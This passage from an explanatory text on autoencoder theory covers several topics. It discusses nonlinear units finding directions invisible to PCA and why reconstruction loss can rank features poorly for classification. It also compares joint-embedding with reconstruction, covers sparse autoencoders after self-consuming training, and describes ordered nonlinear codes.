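I would not put much weight on this yet. The evidence is one set of curves for a bottleneck of 8 and a single learning rate, averaged over runs with different seeds and batch sizes. The runs differ in when their error drops, so averaging can blur separate steps into one smooth decline. The grid's symmetry also gives groups of directions nearly equal variance, and even a linear network would learn the directions in such a group together. Training used Adam, which rescales the gradients and may weaken the link between variance and learning speed. Weinmann and Klopotek call for more investigation.

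In the same study, many of the shallower networks with small bottlenecks lost some of their earlier accuracy in reconstructing large-scale averages while improving on small patches. This is harder to reconcile with the linear theory, because in a linear network that starts with small weights aligned with the data, the strength of a direction only rises towards its final value. A nonlinear decoder's outputs need not lie in a plane, so training can improve one kind of detail at the expense of another. The deepest networks often failed outright. At the fastest learning rate, they returned the same average grid for every input.

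### A direction with no trace in the covariance

Earlier sections described several nonlinear results that depart from the linear theory: posterior collapse that depends on the starting noise level, memorised images, and peaks in test error. More fundamentally, a linear autoencoder responds only to the covariance of its data. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) constructed data with a direction that a linear autoencoder misses for this reason.

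The data have two perpendicular directions, a visible one u and a hidden one h. Every example has two latent numbers, a and b. Its coordinate along u is the sum of a and noise of variance 1. Its coordinate along h is the sum of b and noise of variance 1, divided by a constant so that the coordinate has variance 1. All other coordinates are noise with variance 1.

In their main example, a is a standard Gaussian variable, and b is −√2 when |a| is below about 0.67 and +√2 otherwise, so each value of b occurs half the time. The two latent variables are dependent, since a determines b, but they are uncorrelated because a and −a always give the same b. Examples far from the center along u, on either side, tend to have positive coordinates along h, and examples near the center tend to have negative ones, so the data form a blurred U. The covariance matrix has variance 2 along u and 1 in every direction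 perpendicular to u, so it can't be used to distinguish h from the noise directions.

Now take an autoencoder with one hidden unit and tied weights w of length 1. Let z = wᵀx be the unit's input and φ its activation function. The loss is the average of

‖x‖² + φ(z)² − 2zφ(z)

For a linear unit, the last two terms add up to −z², so training moves the weights toward the direction with the most variance. For a ReLU unit, they add up to −z² when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so only inputs with positive z affect the direction the unit learns.

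In the linear case, tilting w slightly from u towards h has no first-order effect on the loss, because that effect is proportional to the average product of the coordinates along u and h, which is zero. But among examples with positive coordinates along u, larger values along u go with larger values along h, so the tilt lowers the ReLU unit's loss. With unlimited data, the unit's best direction is about 12° from u.

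A tanh unit doesn't gain, because it treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically and the two arms of the U cancel. It can find h if b is instead related to a³, and in that case a ReLU unit can fail. Conde Mendes and colleagues classify the common activation functions by what they find quickly, starting from random weights:

| Activation | Visible direction | Hidden, b related to a² | Hidden, b related to a³ |
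|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | no | no |
| Quadratic | no | no | no |
| tanh | yes | can fail | yes |
| ReLU | yes | yes | can fail |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | yes | yes | yes |

(The entries for success assume a particular fixed length of w. Some other lengths can make these networks fail too.)

The network still learns the visible, high-variance direction u first. From a random start, the overlap of w with u grows exponentially. When b is related to a², the overlap with the hidden direction h then grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the overlap with u, so the network needs u to find h.

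These training results are proved for gradient flow on unlimited data. For finite data sets, the researchers used the replica method to calculate the minimum of the training loss, and their calculations matched simulations with 2,000 dimensions in the examples they present. In the U-shaped example, the linear autoencoder starts to detect u once n exceeds d, the same spike threshold as before. Above this threshold, an algorithm designed for this model detects both directions. The nonlinear autoencoders needed more examples than the linear one to detect either direction, so the linear network is the better choice for finding u alone.

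### Why test loss gives the wrong ranking

The linear autoencoder always has the lowest reconstruction error in this comparison. A single hidden unit can only produce outputs on the line through w, whatever its activation function, and the linear unit returns the point on that line closest to the input. In the U-shaped example with unlimited data, the linear network's error is d − 1, while the ReLU network's is about d − 0.02.

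Suppose the task is then to predict the sign of an example's coordinate along h, using only the sign of z. The linear network is right half the time, which is no better than chance. The ReLU network, with its tilt of 12°, is right about 55% of the time. This is a modest gain, but someone choosing between the two by test loss would have picked the linear network. Test loss can also rank nonlinear networks in the wrong order for this task. In the finite-data calculations, ReLU had a higher test loss than ELU but did better on the sign task when there were enough examples.

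This network has tied weights, which Refinetti and Goldt found very damaging to reconstruction. The two results are compatible because a network can reconstruct badly and still have weights that point in a useful direction.

### Is high variance a sign of usefulness?

Training for reconstruction may discard the useful direction even when the covariance contains it. For the four points (±3, ±1), with the sign of the second coordinate as the class label, a linear autoencoder with k = 1 keeps the first coordinate. Its squared error is 1 per point, and its code contains no information about the label. Keeping the second coordinate would raise the error to 9 but allow perfect classification.

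Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that the directions with the most variance in natural images are often of little use for predicting labels. They first analyze a linear network that uses one shared code to predict labels and reconstruct the input. The loss is the label error plus c times the reconstruction error. As c grows, the best code moves from the least-squares solution for the labels to PCA. For the four points with labels ±1, keeping the first coordinate gives a loss of 1 + c and keeping the second gives 9c, so once c exceeds 1/8 the best code keeps the first coordinate, which is useless for predicting the labels.

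The alignment between reconstruction and classification can be measured by how much of the label structure is in the first k principal directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four points score 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. On images without backgrounds, alignment was high even when k was 20% of the input dimension. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but fewer classes. On TinyImagenet, a set of more varied photographs, it rose only in proportion to k.

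To test the idea on a nonlinear classifier, they projected all the images onto part of the space before training a ResNet9, a small convolutional network. On TinyImagenet, the network reached 45% test accuracy with the top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which hold only 20%. (The two sets overlap slightly.) Data sets without backgrounds were again the exception.

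Image variances fall so steeply that the bottom set must also contain far more directions than the top one, which may account for some of its advantage. The experiment still shows that the directions that explain most of the pixel variance are not always the ones a classifier needs.

Balestriero and LeCun tracked the error of deep autoencoders along the principal directions of the images. Both convolutional and fully connected networks reduced the error in the top directions first, as the linear theory predicts. This order may explain why features for recognition keep improving long after the reconstructions look good. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, with a linear decoder and a sufficiently flexible encoder, the nonlinear problem is equivalent to the linear one throughout training. For nonlinear decoders, the equivalence holds only at the start of training.

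In nonlinear networks, reconstruction error doesn't determine how well a classifier can use the code. Networks with the same reconstruction error on ten ImageNet classes had classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%. When a linear autoencoder reaches its minimum error, however, its subspace is fixed unless eigenvalues tie, and so is what a linear classifier can get from the code.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that corrupting the input by masking parts of it can improve the alignment, whereas adding Gaussian noise does not. The Gaussian result fits the linear denoising autoencoder, where equal noise in every direction shrinks the principal directions but never changes their order. The benefit of masking depended on the shape of the mask, the fraction hidden and the data set, so masking would be hard to tune without knowing the task.

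### Predicting representations instead of inputs

Joint-embedding methods make two altered copies, or views, of each example and train the network to give both similar codes, without reconstructing the input. A second condition stops the network from giving every input the same code. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves the linear versions of both approaches exactly.

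Their solutions are easiest to compare when the alterations are noise whose independent components lie along the principal directions. Suppose direction i has variance λ_i in the data and the alterations add variance s_i². A linear network trained to recover the original keeps the k directions with the largest values of

λ_i²/(λ_i + s_i²)

A joint-embedding network keeps those with the largest values of

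λ_i/(λ_i + s_i²)

The first score is the same as the denoising autoencoder's, but with a separate noise level for each direction. The second depends only on the ratio of s_i² to λ_i, so a direction does not score higher just for being large.

The four labelled points have variance 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the label depends on the second. Suppose the alterations add noise to the first coordinate and leave the second alone. Any amount of noise then makes the joint-embedding network keep the second coordinate. The reconstruction network keeps it only if the noise variance is above 72, eight times the first coordinate's variance.

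The advantage reverses if the label depends on the high-variance direction and the alterations are badly chosen. If the alterations add noise of variance 1 to the useful first coordinate and none to the second, the joint-embedding scores are 0.9 for the first and 1 for the second, so that network keeps the wrong coordinate. The reconstruction scores are 8.1 and 1, so the reconstruction network keeps the useful one.

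Van Assel and colleagues prove this pattern in general. If the irrelevant features are large, joint embedding is the better choice because it imposes a strictly weaker condition on the alterations. If these features are small, reconstruction needs less careful design. Van Assel and colleagues also show that extra data can't replace suitable alterations in either method, although it can in supervised learning, where the labels identify the irrelevant features.

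They tested the prediction separately on deep networks. The joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL were considerably more robust to severe image corruption than the masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10 images obscured by artificial fog, adding mild fog to the alterations also made the classes easier to separate. Both results are in the direction the linear model predicts, although deep networks differ from it in many other respects.

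In 2024, Littwin and colleagues used deep linear networks to study how joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict representations, avoid noisy features. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), a paper on training JEPAs for video, cites that analysis.

### A stand-in for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also use the linear autoencoder as a simple substitute for networks they can't analyse directly, such as sparse autoencoders. These nonlinear networks decompose a language model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can try to interpret them one by one. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sparse autoencoder still works after the language model has been trained repeatedly on its own output.

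Their linear analysis replaces the sparse autoencoder with a projection onto k principal directions of the activations. Let P₀ be the projection fitted to the original model, P_t the best projection after t rounds of training, and Σ_t the covariance of the activations at that point. The cost of keeping the old projection is

tr[(P_t − P₀)Σ_t]

Suppose the activations originally have the box's variances of 9, 4 and 1, and k = 2. If training swaps the last two variances, the old projection has an error of 4 and a refitted one has an error of 1. Keeping the old projection therefore adds 3 to the error, which is exactly the part that refitting removes. In general, the added error is at least (λ_k − λ_{k+1}) times the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old and new subspaces, where the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ_t. For the swap, this lower bound is also 3.

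The arbitrary rotation of the hidden units also carries over from the linear theory. Refitting the network may spread a fact that one unit used to represent over many units, even if the reconstruction is good and a linear classifier can still recover the fact from the whole code.

Separately from this argument, Gupte and colleagues trained two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five rounds, each on text generated by the previous round's model. They also trained matched copies on real text for comparison. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. By the fifth round, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of the matched copy for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

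The original sparse autoencoders reconstructed Pythia's activations less and less well compared with the matched copy, but fine-tuning them removed most of the gap. After fine-tuning, classifiers that used all the features were about as good as for the matched copy. Classifiers limited to the best one, two or five features were still worse, which is consistent with the rotation argument.

The results for Gemma were less clear. The reconstruction gap was small in an early layer and large in a late one, and fine-tuning nearly closed it everywhere. But single features did not consistently lose information afterwards. Each sequence of models came from only one training run, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between Pythia and Gemma is due to chance.

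The rotation argument is also weaker for sparse autoencoders than for linear ones. Rotating a sparse code generally makes many more features active, which the training penalises or forbids. Sparse autoencoders therefore lack the exact symmetry of the linear network, and something else has to explain why Pythia's features became less concentrated. Gupte and colleagues conclude from the argument only that features can become less concentrated.

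### Ordered codes in nonlinear networks

The methods for giving each hidden unit its own principal direction also have nonlinear versions. Refinetti and Goldt adapted Sanger's idea to sigmoidal networks by training each unit on the error left by itself and the units before it. On synthetic data, the units converged to the individual principal directions with no loss of accuracy. When they trained a 64-unit network this way on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the first five units alone gave a reconstruction close to the original. After ordinary training, the reconstruction of a sweatshirt from the first five units was mixed with an image of trousers.

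Ranking hidden units by variance works in a shallow network whose units stay nearly linear. *PCAE* addresses the general case, where a nonlinear encoder can compress an important feature into a small range and the decoder can expand it again. A unit's variance is then a poor measure of how much it contributes.

The paper starts with a linear code that only rotates the data. It gives the units increasing weights γ₁ < γ₂ < … and minimises the weighted sum of their variances. For the box, whose variances are 9, 4 and 1, weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give 4.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 10 in the PCA order and 18 in the reverse order. The minimum always puts the directions in decreasing order of variance.

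For nonlinear networks, *PCAE* adds a penalty when the distance between two codes differs from the distance between their inputs, measured along the surface on which the data lie. This stops the encoder from shrinking features. The ordering term equals half the weighted average of the squared distances between pairs of codes. Its weights must stay below 2 so that shrinking the code reduces this term by less than it increases the distance penalty.

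According to a theorem in the paper, the best code preserves all these distances. This is possible only if the surface can be flattened without stretching, which is true of a rolled-up sheet but not of a sphere. On other data, even the code that minimizes the penalty must distort some distances.

The evidence for the nonlinear method is therefore experimental. The test was to count how many units it takes to reach 99% of the code's variance, on artificial images that vary in a known number of ways:

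| Data set | True number | Full method | Without distance penalty | Without ordering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 4 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| 3DShapes | 5 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

The network had 16 hidden units available and gave the same count in every run. An autoencoder trained with the nested errors described earlier needed 7.4 and 6.2 units on average, but the comparison measures relevance differently for it. The ordering term gives the worst counts in the table when used without the distance penalty, although it would be enough for a linear code that only rotates the data.

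The true number of dimensions is unknown for real images. The method estimated 11 for MNIST, where a standard statistical estimator gave 11 to 13, and 16 for CelebA, where the estimator gave 17 to 26. A classifier trained on the method's MNIST codes had an error rate of 1.44%, compared with 1.57% for the nested method, a difference of about one standard deviation.
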